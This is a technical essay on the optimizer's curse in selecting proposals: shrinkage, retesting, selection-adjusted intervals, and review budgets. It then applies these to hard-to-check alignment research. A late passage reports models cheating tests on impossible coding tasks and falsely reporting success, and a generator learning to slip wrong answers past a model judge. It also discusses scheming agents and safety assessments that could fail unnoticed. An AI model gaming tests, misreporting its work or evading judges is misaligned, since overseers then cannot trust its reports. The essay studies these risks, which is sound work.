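The winning score of 82 is a poor forecast of the proposal's worth. A team can improve the forecast by calculating a correction, retesting the proposal, or both. Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. Most remedies correct only the estimate. To also make a better choice, the team needs better evidence before it chooses.

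### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a *prior*, a probability distribution for what the proposal might be worth before anyone scores it. In the normal model, the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value μ, given a score V, is proportional to

exp[−(μ − m)² / (2s²)] · exp[−(V − μ)² / (2e²)].

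The first factor reflects how common such a true value is, and the second how likely it is to produce the score V. Their product is another bell curve. Its mean weights m and V by the inverse of their variances, which gives the formula already used to discount the winning score:

E[μ | V] = (m/s² + V/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²) = m + h² · (V − m).

Its variance is s² · (1 − h²). Replacing each score with this mean is called shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the pool average.

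Shrunken scores don't disappoint on average, however the team selects. To prove this, let v_i be the expected true value of candidate i given all the scores:

v_i = E[μ_i | V_1, …, V_N].

Let w be the candidate that the team selects by any rule that uses only the scores. Once the scores are known, so is w, and therefore

E[μ_w | V_1, …, V_N] = v_w.

Averaging both sides over all possible sets of scores gives E[v_w − μ_w] = 0.

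The proof holds for the top-scored proposal, the top five or the lowest-scored, and it doesn't require normal distributions. When the team chooses, it knows the raw scores but not the true values. The raw scores are unbiased given the true values, whereas the shrunken scores are unbiased given the raw scores. Smith and Winkler call conditioning on the raw scores "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

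However, shrunken scores are biased for individual proposals. If h² is 0.5 and the pool averages 50, proposals worth 75 get shrunken scores of 62.5 on average. The proof also fails if the selection uses anything besides the scores. Suppose a manager reads the ten top-scored proposals and picks the most confidently written one. If the judge overrates confident prose, that proposal is probably worth less than its shrunken score.

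The table applies the formula to the proposal that scored 82 in a pool with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The last column gives the chance that the proposal is worth more than the 60 points the alternative project would achieve.

| Reliability h² | Expected true value | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 52 | 2.6 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 4.6 | 46% |
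| 0.5 | 66 | 5.0 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 76 | 4.0 | nearly 100% |

The first row corresponds to the best model judge in Baig and colleagues' study of safety proposals. By a rough estimate, that judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the researchers' shared opinion. If the team's judge is no better, the winning proposal is worth only about two points more than a randomly chosen one.

### Where the prior comes from

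The calculation treats m, s and e as known. Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst who led work on the charity evaluator's main cost-effectiveness models, argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that people usually have no good basis for a prior. The "wrong-way reduction" in the title, a term coined by the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple-looking solution that requires something nobody has. An organisation could derive a prior from its records if they included many past estimates and precise measurements of how those projects turned out, but most funders have no such records.

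Without data, some people assume that all outcomes are equally likely, and others rely on intuition. Christian Smith objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution", and gives the example of guessing the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation within a lifetime. A person might first guess 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromise on 1 in 1,000. A formal calculation based on such a number seems more rigorous than it is. Coverage Critic recommends comparing several models, learning more about the subject, and funding work whose results will soon show whether the estimates were accurate.

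Similarly, GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its approach to the optimizer's curse is correct, because checking would require true values that it typically doesn't observe.

A wrong prior can still be better than none. If the team multiplies the winner's excess over the pool average by a factor f instead of h², its expected disappointment is

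(f − h²) · (V_w − m).

Suppose the reliability is really 0.1 but the team assumes 0.5. It then expects 66 from a proposal worth about 53, so it is disappointed by 13 points, compared with 29 if it had taken the score at face value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people usually err in this direction. Their priors tend to be wider than the real distribution, so they shrink scores too little and some of the curse remains.

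If reliability is below 0.5, shrinking the forecast by any amount, even all the way to the pool average, brings it closer to the expected true value than leaving it alone. That is a good reason to shrink even when the prior is a guess. But a guessed prior isn't enough to decide whether to run the proposal instead of the 60-point alternative, because that depends on the actual reliability.

The standard reply to the objection is to estimate the prior from the pool. The *hierarchical models* used by Smith and Winkler, and by Gelman's group, do this by inferring m and s from all the scores together. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a simple version for experiments that compare several treatments. This version sets m to the average score and estimates s² by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores.

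This works well when the pool is large and the error variance is known. With 1,000 proposals, a score variance of 100 and an error variance of 50, the estimate of s² is 50 with a standard error of about 4.5. With 20 proposals, the standard error is 32, which makes it hard to tell a reliable judge from an unreliable one.

The error variance is harder to estimate. In an experiment it can be estimated from the number of participants, and on a benchmark from the number of questions. For a judge of proposals, the team needs a second set of scores. The covariance between the two sets equals s² if their errors are independent. If the same model produces both sets, the covariance also includes the effect of any preferences that the model applies both times.

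Suppose the variance of 100 consists of 30 from true value, 20 from the judge's lasting preferences and 50 from noise that changes with each reading. The two sets of scores have a covariance of 50, so the team concludes that the reliability is 0.5 and expects the winner to be worth 66. But the true reliability is 0.3, so the team should expect about 60. A hierarchical model therefore resolves the part of Christian Smith's objection that concerns the spread of the pool, but it can't detect mistakes that the judge repeats.

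The shape of the prior matters too. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated selecting American neighbourhoods by how much children who grow up there later earn. When they used a normal prior estimated from the data, the resulting ranges contained the true value only 1% of the time in some of the 50 urban areas, and little more than 80% of the time in the best. On average, the ranges contained the true value less often in areas where the neighbourhoods' true effects were further from a normal distribution. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) propose a method for online experiments that gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

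### Testing the winner again

A fresh test needs no prior. Let the winner's second score be its true value plus a new error:

V′_w = μ_w + X′_w.

The second test's error did not affect the choice of w, so if that test is unbiased, the winner's second score is right on average, whatever the distribution of true values. The team needs to retest only the winner, and one extra review is enough to remove the average bias, though not to give a precise estimate.

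The winner's score will normally fall when it is retested. With a reliability of 0.5, the second score of the proposal that scored 82 should average 66, with a standard deviation of about 9. It will be 82 or higher only about 3% of the time. A team that sees 66 therefore has no reason to think something has gone wrong. If it averages the two scores to get 74, it keeps half of the bias.

New data are harder to get once an experiment is over. Researchers can split the existing data, using one part to choose the winner and the other to estimate its value, but they then have less information for the choice. Andrews and colleagues measured the effect of this in simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Choosing a site with half of the data lowered the average earnings effect at the chosen site by $514, or about a quarter. *Cross-fitting*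 recovers some of the lost precision by repeating the process with the halves swapped and averaging the two estimates.

Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulated trials of two treatments with 20 to 100 participants. Cross-fitting was best at removing bias from the winner's estimate when the treatments were equal or moderately different, but the uncorrected score did best when they differed greatly. Picking the top result on the full data was the best way to choose the winner in all of these cases. A team that can order new reviews doesn't have to compromise between choosing well and estimating well, because it can use all the existing scores to choose and then order new reviews of the winner alone.

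The retest stays unbiased only if the team doesn't also use it to choose a proposal. If the team retests ten finalists and runs the proposal with the best second score, that score is inflated again, though by less, as with Chen and colleagues' held-out benchmark.

### When both tests make the same mistake

A second judge might share some of the first judge's errors. Let the two judges have equal error variance, and let r be the correlation between their errors on the same proposal. The second judge's expected error on the winner is then

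r · e² / (s² + e²) · (V_w − m),

which is r times the winner's disappointment. The rough estimate of r for three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' main experiment was 0.67. At that value, retesting one model's winner with another removes only a third of the overestimate.

If the judge with lasting preferences scored the winner again, the new score would average 66, although the proposal is worth about 60. The team had already calculated 66 by shrinkage, so the retest would seem to confirm the calculation, but both figures are too high because they include the judge's lasting preference for the proposal.

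Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the same failure can occur with unlimited data. They study analysts who fit a statistical model to past outcomes, use it to find the best decision, and then estimate how good that decision is, again with a model. Many analysts fit the second model to separate data because they believe this removes the curse.

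In one of their examples, a treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises steadily to 100 at a strength of 0.99, then drops to zero at full strength. The past data cover all strengths equally, and the analysts fit a straight line through zero. The line fits very well, with a typical error of 6 points. Because the line keeps rising, the analysts choose full strength and predict a benefit of 99.5, but the true benefit there is zero. A second analyst with new data would fit the same line and confirm the wrong prediction.

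The error arises because the model's shape is wrong in a small region and the optimisation leads to that region. The techniques used to keep more flexible models from fitting noise distort predictions where data are sparse, and a search for the best decision can exploit those distortions too.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a system that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one, but the standard method still reported gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefits of such decisions, 53 used a model for the evaluation, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision.

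The published gains may still be real despite these results. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the researchers behind one refugee system made new estimates from the outcomes of people whose actual placement happened to match the recommendation, and these also showed gains. That method uses outcomes directly, so a model's errors can't inflate the result, but it can be very imprecise when there are many possible decisions.

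Splitting the data does work when the options are few and fixed and the experiment measures each one directly. Scoring a finished training method on new benchmark questions comes close to this, provided the benchmark measures what the team cares about. Asking a second model to judge an untried proposal is closer to the refugee example, because both models' judgments are predictions and may share the same errors. A small pilot experiment would give the team a measurement rather than another prediction.

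### Intervals for a winner

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not account for selection. For the proposal that scored 82, with a standard error e = 7.07 and a reliability of 0.5, the interval runs from 68 to 96. That range excludes the expected true value of 66 and contains the true value only about a third of the time.

Andrews and colleagues construct intervals that are valid whatever the true values are, so they need no prior. The method uses the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's score, L. If the winner's true value is μ and the errors are normal, the probability of a score at least as high as V_w, given that it exceeds L, is

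[1 − Φ((V_w − μ)/e)] / [1 − Φ((L − μ)/e)],

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The corrected estimate is the μ that makes this probability one half, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The values of μ that make it 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

The correction depends heavily on the winner's margin over the runner-up. The corrected estimate for the winner is about 76 if the runner-up scored 78, 66 if the runner-up scored 80, and 48 if the runner-up scored 81. A narrow win is weak evidence that the winner's value is high, because even a much poorer proposal that happened to score above 81 would probably have scored only slightly above it.

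The table compares 95% intervals for the winner when the runner-up scored 80.

| Method | Interval | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 68 to 96 | No selection |
| Shrinkage | 56 to 76 | A correct prior |
| Conditional on winning | −11 to 93 | Only the size and distribution of the errors |
| Simultaneous | 53 to 111 | Only the size and distribution of the errors |

The simultaneous interval is wide enough to cover all 1,000 proposals at once, so it also covers the winner. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid, which makes the conditional calculation but keeps the result inside a slightly wider simultaneous interval. In this example, the hybrid interval could start no lower than about 50. Its guarantee holds on average over winners, but not for each particular winner. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals wider than necessary in their simulations and proposed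 another method for constructing intervals.

With the real neighbourhood data, uncorrected estimates implied that children in the selected neighbourhoods would rank 12.3 percentile points higher in adult income than children in typical ones. Correction reduced this estimate to 10.3 points with the hybrid method and 8.2 with the conditional method. The intervals averaged 1.1 points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional method.

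For JOBSTART, the correction changed almost nothing. The best site, in San Jose, had raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The US Department of Labor then funded a trial of the same programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. San Jose's lead over the other sites in the original JOBSTART trial was so large that the corrected estimate differed from the original by at most $3, even though the winning estimate was too high by nearly $2,000 in simulations based on that trial. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme really had worked better in San Jose, perhaps because of its links with local employers. They had to reconstruct the standard errors because the original researchers no longer had them, but they say plausible errors in the reconstruction would probably not change the conclusion.

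A disappointing retest can therefore have causes other than selection, and the margin of victory helps distinguish them. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) take another approach to the wide conditional intervals by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the selection. This allows shorter intervals, and the selection is still almost as good as choosing the top score. They intend the method for model leaderboards as well as clinical trials.

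All these intervals require the standard error of each score. A benchmark with independent questions provides this. Repeated scores from a model judge measure only the error that changes between readings, so an interval based on them would be too narrow.

### Benchmarks that a search has already used

A program that searches for better instructions for a model uses benchmark questions both to write candidates and to rank them. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a method for reporting results after such a search. The researcher first freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside a pool of questions that the search never used. SIREN then randomly splits this pool in half. It uses the candidates' scores on one half to weight them, then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits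 and reports the mean, with an interval that allows for chance in both the weighting and the scoring.

The experiments covered 11 models with downloadable weights, two search programs, four budgets and two subjects, mathematics and law. The best candidate's score on the whole pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search program. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value. In 167 of 176 cases, SIREN also correctly indicated whether the search had improved on the default instructions, compared with 109 for the best candidate's score.

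This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. A candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. If two candidates answer 40% and 30% of questions correctly, their weights are 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, so a top candidate that really is better than average will appear overestimated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences reflect both estimation errors and different reporting rules.

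SIREN's near-equal weights make its results more stable. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals based on picking a single winner in each division covered the correct value as little as 89.8% of the time, while SIREN's covered it at least 93.7%. But a team that will use only the top candidate needs to know how that candidate does on new questions, and a single fresh test of the winner measures this more directly.

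### Spending 1,000 reviews

The team can use corrected scores and retests to estimate how good its winner is, but not to find a better one. That depends on how the team allocates its reviews before it chooses. With 1,000 reviews, it could review every proposal once or fewer proposals several times each.

Suppose s² = 1 and each review has an independent error with variance e² = 9. The reliability of a single review is then 0.1, close to the 0.09 estimated from Baig and colleagues' researchers before discussion. If n people review each proposal, the error variance of the average is 9/n, and the number of proposals is 1,000/n. The true gain is therefore

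k(1,000/n) / √(1 + 9/n).

| Proposals reviewed | Reviews of each | Reliability of the average | True gain | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 9.23 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.53 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.85 | 1.72 | 0.31 |

The team does best by picking about 50 proposals at random, having 20 people review each, and leaving the other 950 unread. The winner's expected gain is then 82% larger than if every proposal got one review, and its score overstates its value by less than a tenth as much. Reviewing 100 proposals ten times each is nearly as good. If the team reviews fewer than 50, it loses more from having a narrower choice than it gains from more accurate scores.

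The best plan depends on the variance of the reviewers' errors and how correlated those errors are. If a single review has an error variance of 1, reviewing 200 proposals five times each yields a gain of 2.51, compared with 2.29 for reviewing each of the 1,000 once. If the error variance is 9 but the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, additional reviews of the same proposal help less. Ten reviews of each of 100 proposals then yield a gain of 1.34, and 20 reviews of each of 50 yield 1.27.

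The team can do better still by reviewing in two rounds, because a single review is good enough to discard most of the pool, though it is a poor basis for picking a winner. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends examining the apparent front-runners most closely and trying to prove them wrong. Suppose the team reviews 500 proposals once, keeps the top 25, and has 20 new people review each of those. This also takes 1,000 reviews, but the true gain is about 2.2.

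None of these plans includes a fresh test of the winner, but adding one reduces the true gain only slightly. If the team reviews 100 proposals nine times each instead of ten, the true gain falls from 1.82 to 1.77, and 100 reviews remain. If the team uses all of them on the winner, their average is an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, with a standard error of 0.3.

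## Alignment research whose errors no outcome reveals

Suppose the team carries out its winning proposal and gets a detector that catches 95% of the lies in a set of test conversations. The team still doesn't know whether the detector would work on a later model that deceives people in ways nobody thought to test. If that model deceives people successfully, nobody learns that the detector failed. This is hard-to-check research, which means no agreed test distinguishes a good result from a bad one.

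The optimizer's curse still applies to such research, because the proof doesn't require anyone to observe the true values. But the team can no longer work out how large the bias is.

### Reliability without outcomes

If the team could carry out 25 proposals picked at random and measure what each was worth, it could plot true value against score. The slope of the best-fitting line would estimate what share of a score's excess over the average is real. If the true share is 0.5, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.1. The team could also see from the line whether the judge overrates every proposal or overrates the weak ones most.

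Without outcomes, the team has to rely on how far its judges agree. Suppose two judges' scores each have a variance of 100 and their covariance is 50. If the correlation between their errors is r, then s² + e² = 100 and s² + r · e² = 50, which gives

h² = (0.5 − r) / (1 − r).

The last column below applies this reliability to the proposal that scored 82 in a pool averaging 50.

| Error correlation r | Reliability h² | Expected true value of the winner |
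|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 61 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 |

Every row fits the scores equally well. Adding judges doesn't help if their errors are correlated to the same degree, because each new pair has the same covariance. Unless errors are negatively correlated, agreement between judges gives only an upper limit on reliability. The winner is a better use of resources than the 60-point alternative if r is below about 0.27, but the team can't determine from the scores whether r is that low. The team could use a value of r from a benchmark with known answers, but it would have to assume that judges' errors are equally correlated on alignment proposals.

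### How a safety assessment could be wrong without anyone noticing

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that undetected errors could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system they believe is safe. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, so every error in the argument is unintentional.

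The argument begins with the premise that alignment research must rely on proxies. Developers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. Instead they test its honesty in artificial settings, examine its internal activity, or study weaker models that they have deliberately made misaligned. If P is what a proposal achieves on such a proxy, then

V − μ = (V − P) + (P − μ).

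Carrying out the proposal reveals P, and therefore how wrong the judge was about the proxy, but not P − μ, the gap between the proxy and the true value. If that gap were pure noise, choosing the proposal with the highest P would be an ordinary case of the optimizer's curse. Bowkis and colleagues expect the gap to be partly systematic, in which case Smith and Winkler's theorem does not apply.

Bowkis and colleagues also hold that people systematically misjudge some research tasks. Recognising a bus in a photograph is easy even without clear criteria, but deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one is much harder. They point out that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The optimizer's curse does not require systematic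 error, because it arises even when a judge is right on average about every candidate. The aether example makes such error plausible in alignment research but does not show how large it is.

The premise about optimisation pressure partly describes the optimizer's curse. Suppose agents' drafts contain equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If the team discards every draft in which reviewers find an error, this selection alone removes half of all errors, but about 90% of those left are subtle. Training agents on reviewers' approval also changes which errors the agents make, and the total number of errors may not fall. In Zhou's experiment, for example, a generator learned to get wrong answers past a model judge.

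Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Developers caught these cases, so the rates don't measure how many errors escape notice.

The remaining main premise is that models' outputs share errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is safe but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Every paper is reassuring if it isn't scheming, and each independently has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. Ten reassuring papers then lower the probability of scheming to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a wrong theory makes every paper reassuring, the probability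 is about 9%. A hundred more reassuring papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

This mistake can occur without selection, so it isn't the optimizer's curse. It resembles the shared error in the panel of judges, which remains however many judges join. Relying on a few key papers could avoid the problem, but if an agent picks them, its errors in judging papers affect the result.

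Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find than people's. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Physicists could correct their mistakes because later experiments exposed them, but an over-optimistic safety assessment might go unnoticed until the harm it was supposed to prevent occurs.

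That last step is strongest for systems more capable than people. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, and that researchers can test methods on weaker models at low risk. The comparison with human research also rests on argument rather than measurement. In Baig and colleagues' study, human safety researchers hardly agreed about proposals before discussing them, so the human standard may not be high.

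### What experiments can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, largely because he thinks much of the work can be checked. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they only check whether a number improved. In the second, which he calls normal science, they also have to interpret results, but experiments or mathematics limit what they can reasonably conclude. In the third, conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they never see the answer. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because it made testable predictions.

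Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research normal science. Researchers can train a model to misbehave, examine its internals and repeat the experiment at computer speed, which biologists can't do with people. He proposes automating this work first and using it to develop ways of evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with its help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how often reviewers find them.

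Such experiments would provide the outcomes that the team lacks, though on different questions. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests, using problems that only experts can judge or research completed after a model's training data ends. They caution that nobody can directly measure whether performance on these tests carries over to a task that nobody can evaluate. Performance can carry over poorly even between tasks with known outcomes. Bansal and colleagues' best forecaster, for instance, was much more accurate in some machine learning competitions than in others.

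A related objection is that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power if it could. Carlsmith replies that he can be confident his friend Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. Evidence from ordinary situations can support predictions about new ones, but how much support it gives depends on how similar the situations are. Carlsmith can also draw on a lifetime of experience with other people when he predicts what Bob will do.

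He also separates evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. If the team knows that its generator wasn't trained to impress reviewers, it has some reason to think that the judge's errors aren't largest on the weakest proposals. The scores alone can't provide this evidence about the covariance between value and error. It is harder to get about an AI system than about a colleague, and a scheming system could fake it.

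The two positions are closer than they appear. Carlsmith's immediate goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he is only cautiously optimistic that reaching it won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement, which is the step that most worries Bowkis and colleagues.

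Wen and colleagues go further for problems with a measurable outcome, saying that automating research on them is already practical. They also suggest that, if only results matter, it is debatable whether such research needs taste or "just diversity". The formula for the true gain, k(N) · s · h, supports the case for diversity when tests are accurate and easy to run. The team can then test every proposal, so h is close to 1 and the gain depends on how many distinct candidates there are and how much they differ. When the team can't test its proposals, h measures taste, the judge's ability to tell good proposals from bad.

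Wen and colleagues hope that a general method for training strong models under weak supervision would extend automation to problems without measurable outcomes, with people as the weak supervisors. But the score that guided their agents compares a student model with one trained on correct labels, which don't exist for hard-to-check research. Nobody could compute the score for such research, so the method would have to work there the first time.

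Even when an outcome can be measured, researchers can misinterpret the score. On the mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem is often correct, which let them predict labels without using the weak teacher. Tricks of this kind also raised scores on test data from different sources, so an ordinary test on new data didn't expose them. The researchers recognised the problem because they knew what the task was for. The same doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' alignment benchmarks, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" in its summary of that work.

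### What a proof checker can settle

A precise mathematical statement of the goal would remove some of this uncertainty. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks every step. For practical purposes, the checker is always right about whether a proof establishes the statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended.

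Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that computer proof checking makes human oversight manageable. Almost nobody can check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, but its statement is short. A person can check that the Lean statement matches the theorem and let the computer check the proof. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but considers checking the statement far easier than checking the proof.

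How much a checker helps depends on where the judge's errors come from. Suppose that in a pool of 100 proposals, true quality has variance s² = 1 and the judge's errors have variance e² = 9. If 8 of the 9 units of error variance come from mistakes about whether an argument is valid, a checker that removes those mistakes reduces e² to 1 and raises the true gain from 0.79 to 1.77. If 8 units come from mistakes about whether the argument addresses the right problem, the checker can remove only the other unit, so e² falls to 8 and the gain rises to 0.84.

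Mathematicians have begun to measure how often statements are wrong. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of research problems written in Lean, calls a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one a *misformalization*. Its maintainers had fixed 291 of these when they described the project in 2026, and 511 by October. Some came from faulty translation into Lean, others from details that the original text left out or got wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems and reviewed the results, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

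Selecting the statements that an agent can prove also selects for these mistakes, as in the optimizer's curse, because a mistake often makes a statement easier to prove. Suppose 5% of statements contain such a mistake, and an agent can prove 60% of those but only 2% of the faithful ones. About 61% of the statements it proves will then contain a mistake.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern without using Lean in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of its answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50 answered a different reading of the question, often a trivial one. The proportion of misreadings would probably have been lower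 if the agent had known the website's definitions, but in one case the website had copied Erdős's text accurately and Erdős himself had misstated the problem. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification can't help with these difficulties.

Fixing the statement before the search begins does help. The agents in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) could edit the proof but not the theorem. People then have one statement to check, however many proofs the agents attempt. The search can also reveal a bad statement. For two Erdős problems, the agent found proofs under one meaning of "density". The problems were then reworded to specify another meaning, and the agent solved those versions too. It also solved a version of a problem from Ben Green's list that used real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he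 had meant complex-valued ones.

Some mistakes make a statement harder to prove. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, found three false statements that had passed several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger changes, until a person constructed counterexamples. Such failures give people a reason to recheck a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is easy to prove, so it is more likely than a false one to end up as a winning result.

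Green could say what he had meant, but nobody can yet say precisely what "the model does not deceive its users" means. Suppose a proposal defines deception as asserting something that the model internally represents as false, and proves that its detector catches every case. The proof does not cover a model that misleads people with carefully chosen truths. If each of 1,000 proposals supplies its own definition, the proposals whose definitions leave out the hard cases will be the easiest to prove. Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Carlsmith counts formalising the concepts of alignment as conceptual research, the kind that people evaluate least well. A proof checker therefore shortens the text that the team must judge, but judging it may still be hard.

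### Whether the client has to be an expert

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the person asking for the research is usually the main bottleneck. He illustrates this with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request is impossible. An expert who hands over something that merely looks right may satisfy such a client better than one who explains the problem. Trial and error doesn't help a client who can't tell when something has gone wrong.

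In a published reply, a reviewer of the essay argues that it neglects the main reason for hope, which is that checking an idea is easier than having it. If this were mostly false, the reviewer says, even someone who solved alignment couldn't convince others, and open debate would never favour good ideas. The reviewer adds that an AI could be trained to explain its answers in the way most useful to its audience, but concedes that nobody could easily test whether this training carries over to alignment research, and that a reckless laboratory might just follow its AI's reckless plans. The reviewer thinks outsourcing the research to AI could still help a cautious laboratory that moves one step at a time and has strong safeguards against deception, which don't yet exist.

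The mathematical results give some support to both sides. Feng and colleagues' experts rejected 137 flawed answers to problems they hadn't solved themselves, so they could check answers without first finding the solution. But the final round of checks, which was the longest and hardest part of the work, substantially reduced the number of answers that seemed both correct and relevant. The experts could also consult a literature and other specialists who understood the questions, while a team choosing among proposals for detecting deception has much less to consult.

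Checking can also be too unreliable for selection even when it is easier than generating, because a judge that is right about most proposals may be wrong about the one it ranks first out of 1,000.

Wentworth advises learning more about alignment before delegating it, and he expects even partial understanding to help. The normal model supports this. With 100 candidates and s = 1, reducing the judge's typical error from 3 to 2 raises the true gain by 41%, from 0.79 to 1.12. To get the same improvement from a larger pool, the team would need about 3,000 candidates. But without outcomes, the team can't confirm that its own errors have shrunk, and greater agreement among its members might only mean that they have learned the same mistakes.
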